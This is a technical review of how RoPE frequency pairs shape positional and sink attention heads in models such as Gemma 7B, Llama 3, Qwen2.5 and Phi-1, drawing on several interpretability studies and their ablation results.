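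Barbero and colleagues expected the looser fit. A diagonal head only needs queries and keys that point the same way, which training can achieve by making the query and key weights alike. In a previous-token head, the two sets of weights have to differ by one step of rotation, a different angle in every pair, and this is harder to learn.

Imperfectly learned steps are a plausible reason for the shortfall, but they can't account for all of it. If training had missed the steps entirely and made every key identical to every query, each pair would be out of line at offset 1 by its own step. No step is larger than 1 radian, so the logit would still be at least 54 per cent of the bound. The real head never gets above 45 per cent, so something besides the imperfect steps is lowering its logits.

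One possible explanation is how the bound is computed. The paper's table lists a bound for BOS, which has no previous token, so the bounds appear to use each token's own key. A logit at offset 1 uses the previous token's key. If that key is shorter than the token's own, the logit would fall below the listed bound even with perfect alignment.

The slow pairs are another possible cause. If their query and key parts point in roughly opposite directions, they subtract about the same amount from the logit of every nearby token. This would pull all the logits away from the bound but leave the attention weights almost unchanged. It would also explain why the logits at offset 0 are near zero. In the exact construction they would be at least 54 per cent of the peak, but in the real head they are at most 24 per cent. Barbero and colleagues found a slow pair that subtracts in this way in another head,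 which attends to apostrophes. For head 8 they give only the total logits, which don't show whether its slow pairs do the same.

The paper describes what Gemma 7B has learned as "strikingly similar" to the construction in the theorem. This fairly describes the diagonal heads at offset 0. For the previous-token head, the figures support the weaker claim that its logits are much higher at offset 1 than at offset 0 and that its long fast pairs can produce the difference.

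### The same measurements in Llama 3.1 8B

Barbero and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, which has a base of 500,000 and a training context of 128,000 tokens. The slow pairs again have the longest queries and keys, and the value vectors again show no pattern. The long pairs start at about pair 41 of 64. The paper gives that pair's speed as roughly 0.0001 radians per token, although its own expression, 500,000^(−40/64), equals 0.00027. It also says that the long pairs in Gemma 7B start at a similar speed. They come much later in Gemma's list, where 0.00027 corresponds to pair 115 of 128.

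There is less evidence on positional heads in Llama 3.1 8B. The model uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys. The appendix plots the query lengths for only one group, the fourth in the last layer. Head 3 in this group is a diagonal head, and its queries have clearly more length in the fast pairs than those of the other heads. The appendix includes no previous-token head and no comparison of Llama logits with their upper bound.

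The often-repeated statement that the findings carry over to Llama is only partly true. The general preference for slow pairs also appears in Llama, and the link between fast pairs and diagonal attention appears in one head. The study found fast pairs being used to attend to the previous token only in Gemma 7B. Cheng and colleagues later listed many heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct that favour offset 1. Their strongest diagonal head in that model is the fifteenth in the last layer. With four heads to a group, this is the third head of the fourth group, so it is probably the counterpart of the one in the appendix.

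### From long pairs to necessary pairs

The evidence so far comes from observing an unaltered model. Heads 5 and 8 have long fast pairs and attend by position. The arithmetic of rotation makes it very plausible that the long fast pairs explain the positional attention. A direct test would change the fast pairs in a trained head and check whether the pattern survives, which Barbero and colleagues did not do. Their p-RoPE experiments trained new models from scratch and measured how well these predicted text, so they don't show what any particular head in Gemma 7B relies on.

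In January 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested which pairs the first-layer previous-token head depends on. They left a selection of pairs unrotated, recalculated the attention weights and measured how much weight remained on the original offset. With some fast pairs unrotated, the head's average weight on offset 1 fell from 0.904 to 0.043. Doing the same to a selection of medium pairs, or of slow pairs, left it at 0.902. This is much better evidence than length alone, and it shows that the head depends on the rotation of its fast pairs, while the rotation of the slower pairs they tested contributes almost nothing to the pattern.

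The diagonal heads were less fragile. Leaving fast pairs unrotated lowered the weight on offset 0 from 1.000 to 0.884 in the first-layer head and to 0.680 in the last-layer head. Both heads partly depend on fast rotation, but much of the pattern survives. The remaining fast pairs may be enough to maintain it. It could also survive because these heads partly match each token with itself.

Previous-token heads in some other models also depend on rotation. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) removed the rotational phase from one head at a time in Llama 3 8B and two Pythia models, then measured the error on text that an induction circuit can complete. In each model, the error rose most when the altered head was one of the two strongest previous-token heads. In Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.30 to 0.91. In the smaller Pythia model, the altered head also lost its peak at offset 1. This intervention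 acts on phase, so it doesn't show which rotation speeds the heads need.

A head in Gemma 7B can have long fast pairs without being purely positional. The apostrophe head, for example, uses fast pairs to pick out the previous token, but attends to it only if that token is an apostrophe.

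## Fixed-offset heads in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi

The evidence so far comes mostly from a few heads in Gemma 7B. Cheng and colleagues (ICML 2026) searched every head in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for heads that attend at a fixed offset. They call these heads slash-dominant because, in a table of attention weights with queries as rows and keys as columns, their attention forms a slanting line parallel to the diagonal.

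### How many heads there are

A head is slash-dominant at offset Δ if its average weight(i, i − Δ) is at least a threshold κ. The average runs first over all positions in a prompt that have a token Δ places back, then over many prompts.

Cheng and colleagues set κ at 0.1 and tested offsets 0 to 4. They took 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents, and cut each to 6,000 tokens. They excluded attention weights involving the first four positions because early tokens often act as attention sinks, which collect weight when a head has nothing else to attend to. Counting the heads in the paper's lists gives these totals.

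| Offset | Gemma 7B (448 heads) | Llama 3 8B Instruct (1,024 heads) | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (784 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 61 | 23 |
| 1 | 39 | 50 | 86 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 43 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A head can appear in more than one row. In Llama, 11 of the 50 heads at offset 1 also qualify at offset 0.

The heads at offset 1 make up about 9 per cent of all heads in Gemma, 5 per cent in Llama and 11 per cent in Qwen. In Gemma, 21 of the 39 of these heads are in the first five layers. Half of Qwen's are in the first seven of its 28 layers, but another 23 are in the last seven. Llama's are spread more evenly through its 32 layers, although the first layer has eight and the third and fourth have none.

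These totals overstate the number of separate solutions the models have learned, because Llama and Qwen use grouped-query attention, and heads that share keys often qualify together. All four heads in the first group of Llama's first layer are on the list for offset 1, as are five of the seven heads in one group of Qwen's layer 25.

Most of the listed heads are also fairly weak. The three highest average weights on offset 1 are 0.904, 0.364 and 0.333 in Gemma; 0.560, 0.516 and 0.333 in Llama; and 0.699, 0.664 and 0.655 in Qwen. If a previous-token head must put more than half of its weight on offset 1, Gemma has one, Llama has two and Qwen has at least three.

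An average also doesn't show how the weight varies between positions. A head that averages one third might put a third of its weight on the previous token at every position, or all of its weight there at one position in three, like a head that responds only to apostrophes. Du and colleagues separate these cases with a stricter definition, which requires at least a fraction 1 − η of positions to each put at least 1 − ε of their weight on the chosen offset. With η = ε = 0.1, a head must average at least 0.81 to pass, so only Gemma's strongest offset-1 head could.

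### Attention on random tokens

Cheng and colleagues next replaced the documents with 500 sequences of 6,000 tokens drawn at random from the model's whole vocabulary. If a head found the previous token through grammar or meaning, its pattern should disappear. Instead, the average weight on offset 1 rose in eight of the nine heads just mentioned, from 0.904 to 0.999 in Gemma's strongest head and from 0.516 to 0.701 in one of Llama's. In the ninth, a first-layer head in Qwen, it fell from 0.655 to 0.572.

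Random text is a good test at offset 1 because only position connects a token to the one before it. It is a weaker test at offset 0, where a head that uses position looks the same as one that matches each token with copies of itself. Qwen's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so a token in one of these sequences has less than a 4 per cent chance of having occurred earlier, and a head that matches copies would also put nearly all its weight on offset 0.

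In a summary of the work for general readers, Cheng and colleagues write that slash-dominant heads "do not depend on the input prompt". A head's preferred offset stays the same across prompts, but the share of attention it puts there varies. One Gemma head in layer 14 puts 0.333 of its attention on the previous token in documents and 0.752 in random tokens, so something in ordinary text must draw attention to other positions. At larger offsets, the share is sometimes lower in random tokens. A Qwen head in layer 7 puts 0.114 of its attention at offset 4 in documents and 0.049 in random tokens.

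The paper also calls the patterns intrinsic to the model architecture. But all the heads in Llama have the same architecture and only 5 per cent of them reach the threshold at offset 1, so training must determine which ones do.

### Nearly identical queries and keys

For a head to attend by position on random text, its queries and keys can't depend much on the tokens. Cheng and colleagues tested this by collecting a head's queries, before rotation, into a matrix with one row per token. They then used singular value decomposition to find the direction that accounts for the largest share of the queries' total squared length. A share of 1 would mean every query is a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix would have rank one. They did the same for the keys.

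In each model, the average share over the slash-dominant heads exceeds 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both. The averages over all heads are lower. The token representations that the heads take as input vary far more. In the heads for which the paper gives figures, no single direction accounts for more than 51 per cent of the representations' squared length.

Multiples of one vector can still differ in length, so the researchers also measured the lengths. Their standard deviation was on average at most 12 per cent of the mean. When directions and lengths are nearly constant, the amplitudes and phases in the sum of waves hardly change between tokens, so the logit becomes a function of the offset. *TriAttention* (2026), a paper on compressing the keys and values that a model stores, makes the same simplification by replacing each head's queries and keys with their averages. It then uses the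 resulting waves to predict which distances the head attends to most.

The sameness is often stronger on one side than the other, as in these three heads. (Layer and head numbers start at 1.)

| Head | Share for queries | Share for keys |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 1, head 8 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Llama, layer 15, head 27 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Qwen, layer 22, head 16 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

A share of 0.79 means that a typical key lies about 27 degrees from the main direction, so keys can still differ between tokens. Differences between keys matter more than differences between queries, because they let a head score keys by content even when all the queries are the same. If all the keys were the same, only rotation could distinguish them, whatever the query.

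Cheng and colleagues conclude that content contributes little to these patterns once either the queries or the keys are close to rank one. This follows for Gemma's first-layer head, whose keys barely vary. For the Llama and Qwen heads in the table, it follows only if the previous token's lead is also larger than the differences due to content. Their varied keys could also explain why these heads attend to the previous token less consistently in documents than in random text, though Cheng and colleagues don't test this.

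Similar keys aren't unique to positional heads either. Wertheimer and colleagues found that one direction accounts for over 75 per cent of the keys' squared length in Llama 3 8B on average. The share for Llama's strongest heads at offset 1 is not much higher, at 79 to 86 per cent.

A compression experiment suggests that many of the other directions can be removed. Cheng and colleagues took heads whose queries or keys need few directions and replaced their query and key weights with low-rank versions. This removed 6.5 per cent of Qwen's query and key parameters and left its average score on the original LongBench almost unchanged, at 37.84 compared with 37.80 before. In Llama, removing 5.9 per cent lowered the average only from 38.6 to 38.0, but the score on code fell from 49 to 36. The experiment compressed any head that met the criterion, so it doesn't show the effect of compressing slash-dominant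 heads alone.

### Where the sameness comes from

The similar queries and keys must come from the token representations, the head's weights or both, but neither is close to rank one by itself. Cheng and colleagues traced the cause in the first layer, where each representation is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that the model stores for that token.

In Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings share a component. For each head, the researchers found the input directions that contribute most to its queries and to its keys, then projected every token in the vocabulary onto each. In Gemma's first-layer previous-token head, the standard deviation of these projections is only 6.9 per cent of their mean for the query direction and 6.2 per cent for the key direction. In Llama's strongest first-layer head at offset 1, the figures are 20 and 25 per cent. Along a random direction, the projections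 are scattered around zero, with a standard deviation about ten times the mean in both models.

The embeddings lie near the surface of a cone, all at roughly the same angle to its axis. The head's weights amplify the component along the axis, which makes the differences between tokens comparatively small. Wendler's hand-built head similarly read one coordinate that had the same value for every token.

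Qwen2.5 gets the same result from its biases, which are constant vectors that the model adds to every query and key. In one first-layer head, the key bias is 467 units long, while the part of the key that depends on the token averages 7. The keys are therefore almost identical, with a share of 0.999. The query bias in that head is only about twice as long as the part that depends on the token. (One sentence in the paper has the comparison backwards, but its table and its conclusion agree that the biases are larger.)

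Without rotation, such a bias would have no effect on the attention weights, because adding the same vector to every key adds the same amount to all of a query's logits, and this cancels in the softmax. RoPE rotates the bias by a different angle at each position, so the amount it adds to a logit can depend on the offset.

This explains only the first layer. Most of the offset-1 heads are in later layers (33 of 39 in Gemma, 42 of 50 in Llama and 79 of 86 in Qwen), where each representation also contains the output of earlier layers. The study measures similar queries and keys in those heads but doesn't trace where the similarity comes from.

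### Leaving some pairs unrotated

Cheng and colleagues ran the unrotating test, described earlier for Gemma's first-layer head, on heads in all three models. They divided each head's 64 pairs into three bands and unrotated six pairs at a time, spaced evenly across one band. In the fast band these were pairs 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21. An unrotated pair still contributes to the logit, but its contribution no longer depends on the offset. In Llama 3, the bands cover these speeds:

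| Band | Pairs | Speed (radians per token) | Period (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 to 21 | 1 to 0.017 | 6 to 380 |
| Medium | 22 to 42 | 0.013 to 0.00022 | 470 to 28,000 |
| Slow | 43 to 64 | 0.00018 to 0.0000025 | 35,000 to 2.6 million |

The fast band is far wider than the group of "fastest" pairs that Barbero and colleagues describe in Gemma. Llama's pair 21 turns at about the same speed as Gemma's pair 58, which is nearly halfway down Gemma's list of 128 pairs. Barbero and colleagues don't say how they divided that list.

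These are the average weights on offset 1 for the three strongest heads in each model.

| Head | Unaltered | Six fast pairs unrotated | Six medium pairs unrotated | Six slow pairs unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 1, head 8 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Gemma, layer 20, head 14 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Gemma, layer 14, head 4 | 0.333 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Llama, layer 1, head 3 | 0.560 | 0.114 | 0.530 | 0.557 |
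| Llama, layer 15, head 27 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Llama, layer 2, head 21 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.331 | 0.341 |
| Qwen, layer 22, head 16 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| Qwen, layer 14, head 14 | 0.664 | 0.108 | 0.629 | 0.654 |
| Qwen, layer 1, head 7 | 0.655 | 0.120 | 0.558 | 0.647 |

In Llama and Qwen, leaving six fast pairs unrotated removes 80 to 90 per cent of the weight on the previous token. Leaving medium pairs unrotated removes only 1 to 5 per cent in Llama and 5 to 15 per cent in Qwen, and leaving slow pairs unrotated makes almost no difference. This is the first direct evidence in Llama that heads need fast rotation to attend to the previous token, and it covers heads in the middle of the model as well as in the first two layers.

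The weight of two Gemma heads falls by the same amount whichever band the researchers alter. This is odd, because three sets of pairs with such different speeds should not have identical effects. Perhaps the drop comes from some other difference between the altered and unaltered runs. If so, none of the changes had a measurable effect on these two heads, and the first-layer head is the only evidence from Gemma at offset 1.

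As in Gemma, diagonal heads lose less here. Llama's strongest diagonal head falls from 0.961 to 0.653 when six fast pairs stay unrotated, and Qwen's two strongest both start at 1.000 and stay at or above 0.943.

The result for slow pairs is weaker evidence than it seems. Over a text of 6,000 tokens, pair 43 in Llama turns by only about 1.1 radians, and every later pair turns by less. Stopping that rotation changes the logits of nearby tokens very little, even if the pair is long and important for some other purpose.

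The experiment also does not show which fast pairs a head relies on. If the six fast pairs had equal strength, pair 1 would account for about four fifths of their combined ability to separate the previous token from its neighbours, and pairs 13, 17 and 21 together for less than 1 per cent. The large effect of the "high-frequency" band could therefore come mostly from the fastest one or two pairs. Altering one pair at a time would test this.

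*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* supports the link between previous-token attention and high rotary frequencies across more heads. It scores each head on how much it attends to the previous token and on how directional its rotary interactions are. In Llama, the two scores have a correlation of 0.50 overall and 0.68 at high frequencies. Even a correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of the variation between heads unexplained.

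### Heads with large offsets

Cheng and colleagues also searched Llama and Qwen for heads with fixed offsets between 500 and 5,000 tokens. For this search they lowered the threshold to 0.001, about five times what each token would get if attention were spread evenly over 5,000 tokens. They found four such heads in Llama and many in Qwen. Most of these patterns also persist on random tokens, and removing the rotation from six fast pairs weakens every pattern they tested.

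Position aliasing probably explains some of them. Offset 2,294 (or a neighbouring offset) qualifies in 15 Qwen heads, many of which also attend to the previous token. With Qwen2.5's base of 1,000,000, each of the seven fastest pairs completes close to a whole number of turns between offset 1 and offset 2,294, so a head tuned to offset 1 would also give some weight to offset 2,294. In the strongest of these heads, that weight is about 0.007. Leaving six medium pairs unrotated nearly doubles it, to 0.014. This suggests that the medium pairs help suppress attention to such distant offsets, even though they are barely needed to distinguish the previous token from its neighbours.

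### The pulse condition and the training theorem

The waves in a positional head must agree at one offset and largely cancel elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues turn this requirement into a condition on the rotation speeds. For the pairs that a head uses, and for every whole number x from −N to N, where N is the length of the text,

Σ cos(gₚ·x) is within L·C₁/N of C₁ + C₂ if x = 0, and of C₂ otherwise

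Here L, C₁ and C₂ are constants. A graph of the sum would be flat except for a single spike at zero. Setting the phases as in the ideal construction moves the spike to offset 1. The condition also requires the pairs carrying content to rotate very slowly, at no more than about 1/N² radians per token.

The researchers tested the first part by plotting the sum for each model's active pairs, which they define as those whose average contribution is more than a tenth of the largest. They conclude that all three models meet the condition, but the plots support only a loose resemblance to it. If Llama's 21 fast pairs have equal amplitudes, the sum is still 93 per cent of its maximum one token away from the peak and about 11 per cent 30 tokens away. The curve is rounded at the top and falls most steeply several tokens from the peak.

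The condition cannot be met exactly in a long text. Away from the peak, a sum of 21 cosines with different frequencies has a typical size of √(21/2), or about 3.2, which is 15 per cent of its maximum. That typical size doesn't depend on the length of the text, but the permitted error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A trained head can work without such a clean spike, because softmax can turn a modest lead in the logits into a large difference in weight.

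The condition is an assumption in a theorem about training a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. The prompt alternates inputs and labels (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on) and ends with an input that has no label. Each label is the dot product of its input with a hidden vector that changes from prompt to prompt. To predict the missing label, the model can find an earlier copy of the final input and repeat its label, so each label's position needs information about the input just before it.

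In the first stage of training, gradient descent adjusts only the first layer. Under the assumptions, that layer learns to put at least 1 − ε₁ of its attention on the previous token, where ε₁ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In the second stage, the second layer learns to attend to labels whose inputs match the final input. Together, the two layers form an induction circuit.

Barbero and colleagues had proved that suitable weights exist, and this theorem adds a setting in which training finds them. The setting is heavily simplified:

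- Every token's embedding contains the same constant vector, which puts the embeddings on a cone by design.
- The first layer's queries and keys can read only that constant vector, so they can't use content at all.
- The key weights are fixed, and training changes only the query weights, one layer at a time.
- The inputs come from a small set of vectors at right angles to each other.
- Position is assigned to the pairs that satisfy the pulse condition and content to very slow pairs before training starts.

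The theorem cannot explain why models divide the work between fast and slow pairs, because its last assumption already includes that division. The previous token is also the right target only because each label directly follows its input. Cheng and colleagues point out that a larger gap between input and label would produce a head with a larger offset.

### A one-radian phase in Phi-1

Removing a pair's rotation shows whether the rotation matters, but doesn't reveal the pair's phase. In the ideal construction, the key must lead the query in each pair by the angle that pair rotates per position, which is 1 radian for the fastest pair.

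Jonasson measured these angles in Phi-1, a small Microsoft model that writes code. Phi-1 rotates only half of the 64 coordinates in each head, which gives 16 rotating pairs. For each pair in all 768 heads, Jonasson computed the average query and the average key before rotation. He then plotted the length of the average key against the angle between the two averages.

In the fastest pair, the heads with the longest average keys cluster around 1 radian, the angle that puts the peak at offset 1. Jonasson suggests that these heads use the pair to select the previous token. (The paper's formula for the dot product has a plus sign where its own definition of the angle requires a minus. With the plus, the peak would fall on the next token, which the causal mask hides.)

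Jonasson found that the longer a pair's average vector is, the less its angle varies between tokens, so averages are a reasonable summary here. Phi-1, like Qwen2.5, adds biases to its queries and keys. These could supply a constant angle, but Jonasson doesn't test whether they do.

This is the closest match so far between a trained model and the phases that the construction requires, but the evidence is only a pattern in a plot. Jonasson doesn't count the heads in the cluster, measure how much they attend to the previous token or test the effect of altering the pair. Of the fast pairs, he discusses the angle only for the fastest. A full match would also require the query and key to be about 0.56 radians apart in the next pair, about 0.32 in the one after that, and so on.

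Another Phi-1 head attends to nearby tokens without relying on the fastest pair, because its target is broad enough not to need it. Several slow and medium-speed pairs together produce a broad peak at offsets 0 and 1, and attention then falls off quickly.

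## What the slow pairs carry

Slow pairs have the longest queries and keys in Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, yet Cheng and colleagues found that stopping their rotation hardly affects heads that attend at a fixed offset. Barbero and colleagues suspect that these pairs match tokens by content, because their angle hardly changes with distance.

How far apart tokens can be before this stability is lost depends on the model. If a query and a key were perfectly aligned in the slowest pair at offset 0, that pair would keep 99.98 per cent of its contribution at a distance of 8,000 tokens in Llama 3 8B, but 65 per cent in Gemma 7B. With the same alignment, Gemma's pair 119 would keep 98 per cent at 1,000 tokens but almost nothing at 8,000, because by then it has turned through about a quarter of a circle. Gemma's slow pairs are therefore stable over a few pages but not over the model's whole context.

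### Three jobs behind one word

Barbero and colleagues call the attention that relies on slow pairs semantic. That word can cover at least three jobs:

- **Content matching.** The pair's contribution differs between ordinary tokens according to what they represent. A query about a password, for example, scores the password's tokens above the rest.
- **Steering attention to a sink.** The pair only has to separate one token, usually BOS, from all the others. It can treat "cat" and "seven" alike.
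- **Lowering the logits of distant tokens.** The contribution depends on distance and can be the same for every token.

Since a pair's length can't tell these jobs apart, the evidence has to come from the vectors themselves or from an experiment.

### The apostrophe head

Barbero and colleagues give the vectors for one head in Gemma 7B, which attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to BOS otherwise. In "I'm", for example, the query at "m" attends to the apostrophe. The logits are about 7 for an apostrophe directly before the query, about 2 for BOS, and between 0 and −12 for everything else, so an apostrophe in that position gets about 150 times the weight of BOS.

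Most of BOS's advantage comes from pair 119. In this pair, all ordinary tokens have nearly the same query, (−4.1, 11.3), and nearly the same key, (11.2, −3.5). BOS has a different key, (−2.5, 1.3). An ordinary query therefore gives these dot products:

with an ordinary key: (−4.1)(11.2) + (11.3)(−3.5) ≈ −85

with the BOS key: (−4.1)(−2.5) + (11.3)(1.3) ≈ +25

Dividing these by √256, or 16, gives logit contributions of −5.3 for ordinary tokens and +1.6 for BOS. The pair therefore raises BOS's logit by 6.9 relative to every ordinary token, which multiplies its relative weight by about 1,000. More than three quarters of that difference comes from lowering the ordinary tokens' logits. Without the pair, some ordinary tokens would have logits of about 5 and BOS would have less than 1, so the head would no longer attend to BOS by default.

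This is the attention-sink function. Pair 119 can't distinguish an apostrophe from other ordinary tokens because they all have the same key in that pair. It subtracts 5.3 from the apostrophe's logit, so the other pairs have to add about 12 to bring the total to 7. Barbero and colleagues attribute the recognition of apostrophes to the fastest pairs, which have visibly large norms in this head's keys. They don't break down the other pairs' combined contribution, so medium-frequency pairs may also help.

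A fast pair can carry content through its amplitude. If an apostrophe's key is long in the fast pairs and other keys are short there, only apostrophes produce a strong wave. If the phases also put that wave's peak at offset 1, the head responds to an apostrophe there but not at nearby offsets. The fast pairs then encode both the token's identity and its position, while the slow pair only separates BOS from other tokens. This nearly reverses the simple division in which fast pairs carry position and slow pairs carry content.

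The head also doesn't fit strictly into either the positional or the semantic category. It behaves like a previous-token head after an apostrophe and like a sink head everywhere else. If one token in fifty were an apostrophe, the head's average weight on offset 1 would be about 0.02, well below the threshold of 0.1 that Cheng and colleagues used. Their search would therefore miss it, even though its behavior depends on which token came just before. A search for long fast pairs would find it, but labelling it positional would misdescribe most of what it does.

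### Why slow matching fails in a long enough text

Every rotating pair eventually goes out of alignment as the distance between tokens grows. Barbero and colleagues also prove a limit on heads with a single rotating pair (Theorem 6.1). If the text can be long enough and the target token can be anywhere in it, such a head can't keep nearly all its weight on the target in every arrangement of the tokens.

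The proof uses two facts. First, a token can hold more than half of the attention weight only if its logit is the highest. Second, because the pair's speed is not a rational multiple of π, some offset brings the pair as close as you like to any chosen angle. Moving a token can therefore make its logit positive or negative.

If the target's logit is positive, we can move the target to an offset where its logit is negative. If its logit is still the highest, every other logit must be negative too, so we can move one of the other tokens to an offset where its logit is positive. That token now has a higher logit than the target, so the target gets at most half of the weight, even though only the order of the tokens has changed. A head without rotation doesn't have this problem because reordering the tokens doesn't change its logits.

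As an example, the next table shows how much pair 119 would contribute to the logit at greater distances, assuming that the published vectors stay the same in longer texts.

| Distance (tokens) | Contribution for an ordinary token | Contribution for BOS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.3 | +1.6 |
| 4,500 | −8.8 | +2.1 |
| 8,000 | −6.6 | +1.3 |
| 12,000 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 15,000 | +4.9 | −1.5 |

Within Gemma's context of about 8,000 tokens, the pair favours BOS at every distance. At 12,000 tokens it no longer separates BOS from the tokens next to it, and at 15,000 it favours those tokens by more than 6. Barbero and colleagues predicted that the mechanism would fail in long texts but did not estimate at what length.

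The theorem covers only one pair, while a real head in Gemma has 128. The paper justifies this by noting that the long bands often concentrate on a single speed. Adding pairs with similar speeds would help little, since they would fail at similar distances, but pairs with very different speeds are harder to misalign all at once. The theorem also sets no bound on the length of the text, so it doesn't establish whether the failure comes at 10,000 tokens or at 10 million.

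The theorem holds at every speed, so it does not favour slow pairs. Speed only determines how soon an aligned pair begins to subtract from the logit, which happens after a quarter of a turn. That takes 2 tokens for the fastest pair, about 7,600 for Gemma's pair 119 and about 640,000 for the slowest pair in Llama 3 8B.

Barbero and colleagues think this is why larger bases help with long texts. In their view, a larger base keeps matching tokens aligned over longer distances, whether or not attention decays with distance. With the old base of 10,000, a pair turning at 1/10,000 of a radian per token would complete about two full turns over Llama 3.1's context of 128,000 tokens. With a base of 500,000, the slowest pair turns by only about 0.3 radians. p-RoPE goes further and doesn't rotate the slowest pairs at all.

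### When the sink stops working

Wertheimer and colleagues observed a practical counterpart of this failure in Llama 3 8B, where the first token's key is unusually short. Most dot products between queries and keys are slightly negative, so a short key, whose product is near zero, scores higher than the rest. Gemma's pair 119 works in much the same way. Its BOS key is only a quarter as long as an ordinary key, and even a BOS key of zero length would have a lead of 5.3.

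The researchers then measured the share of attention the sink receives as the input grows. The share stayed fairly stable up to 8,000 tokens, the length of Llama 3's training texts, and then fell sharply towards zero. When they left out the rotation, it remained roughly constant at all lengths. They conclude that models fail on long inputs because the sink stops absorbing attention that isn't useful elsewhere.

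The slowest pairs are unlikely to be the cause in Llama. At 16,000 tokens, where the sink is already failing, pair 64 has turned by only 0.04 radians. Pairs nearer the middle of the list are more plausible causes. Pair 36 is the fastest that doesn't complete a turn within 8,000 tokens, so beyond that length it and the pairs just after it soon reach angles that didn't occur in training. This is a guess based on the pairs' speeds, because Wertheimer and colleagues measured the total effect of rotation without separating the pairs.

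### Rotary offset features

Jonasson gives a different reason for the length of the slow pairs, which corresponds to the job of lowering distant logits. He takes the average query and the average key in a pair and follows their dot product as the distance grows. If it stays below its value at offset 0 throughout the context, he calls the pair a rotary offset feature. For a context of N tokens, such a pair must satisfy two conditions:

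speed < 2π / N

angle > π + N · speed / 2

The angle is measured from the query to the key, in the direction RoPE turns. The speed condition is needed because a pair that completes a turn comes back to its starting value. The angle condition ensures that the query and key first move towards pointing in opposite directions, and that the context ends before the angle between them returns to its starting value.

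Phi-1 has a context of 2,048 tokens, so the speed limit is 0.0031 radians per token. Pair 11 turns at 0.0032, just above the limit, and pair 12 turns at 0.0018, well below it. As expected from the limit, the longest average keys are much longer in pair 12 than in pair 11.

Jonasson's main example is pair 13 of a Phi-1 head that attends to the nearest few tokens. This pair turns by about 2 radians over the whole context. Its contribution starts at about −35, or −4.4 after division by √64, and hardly changes over the first 50 tokens. Removing it would therefore raise all the nearby logits by about the same amount and leave the pattern of attention among those tokens as it was. At greater distances, the faster pairs sometimes drift back into agreement, which is called position aliasing. Pair 13 turns too slowly to pick out a nearby token, but it lowers the logits at these distances, and without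 it the head would attend to tokens far away. Jonasson showed this by leaving the pair out of a sum of averages, not by altering the running model.

The same pair also selects the head's two attention sinks, the end-of-text marker at the start and the first line break (position 204). Of more than 800 tokens, only these two have keys that give a positive dot product with the average query in pair 13. So one slow pair can do two of the three jobs at once, and neither involves matching the content of ordinary tokens.

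Gemma's pair 119, which Barbero and colleagues offer as a semantic channel, also meets both conditions of Jonasson's definition of a rotary offset feature. Its speed of 0.0002 is below the limit of 0.0008 for 8,000 tokens, and its angle of 4.06 radians is just above the required 3.96. Its contribution for ordinary tokens would return to its starting value after about 9,000 tokens, slightly beyond the context.

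Jonasson checked the two conditions in three models. In the next table, a key counts as long if its average vector in a pair is more than 6 units long.

| Model | Pairs slow enough | Long keys found in those pairs | Long keys that also meet the angle condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 31% | 97% | 88% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 95% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 28% | 92% | 66% |

Nearly all the long keys lie in pairs slow enough to meet the speed limit, which make up less than a third of all pairs. But only about 600 of the roughly 3,800 such pairs across Phi-1's heads have long keys. The speed limit predicts where long keys can occur, but not which heads will have them.

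The limit also fits where the long bands begin in Gemma 7B. Barbero and colleagues put the start at about 10,000^(−0.8), or 0.0006 radians per token, which is near pair 103. Every pair from 101 onwards is within the limit for 8,000 tokens. With the corrected speed of 0.00027 for Llama 3.1 8B, the starting speeds in the two models differ by a factor of a little over 2, compared with a factor of 6 from the printed figures. This strengthens the paper's point that the bands start at similar speeds despite very different bases.

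Llama 3.1's bands begin at pair 41, but for its full context of 128,000 tokens the limit allows only pairs from 50 onwards. The bands would fit the limit for a context of 8,000 tokens, which allows pairs from 36 onwards. Perhaps they formed while the model was trained on shorter texts, before its developers extended the context.

### Very large values in queries and keys

If slow pairs matter for content, damaging them should harm a model's use of its prompt. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*. They call a coordinate massive if its overall size across the text is more than five times the average for its head. These coordinates cluster among the slow pairs of queries and keys, but not in the value vectors. The clusters appear in GPT-NeoX, which uses RoPE, but not in GPT-Neo,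 which has a similar architecture without it.

The researchers replaced the largest query and key values with an average value while the model read the prompt. They then compared tasks that depend on the prompt with questions about facts learned in training. These are some of the accuracies before and after the replacement, in per cent.

| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
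| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| Finding a 6-character passkey in a short text | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 9 |
| Judging film reviews (IMDB) | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Facts about cities | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Facts about celebrities | 92.5 → 82.0 | 95.0 → 73.0 | 93.5 → 71.0 |

Replacing the large values lowered scores far more on tasks that depend on the prompt. Replacing the smallest values changed almost every score by less than 3 points. Another test put false geography into the prompt, and the accuracy of Llama and Qwen on yes-or-no questions about cities fell to about 50 per cent. With the large values replaced, both models did better than chance, perhaps because the false statement no longer affected their answers.

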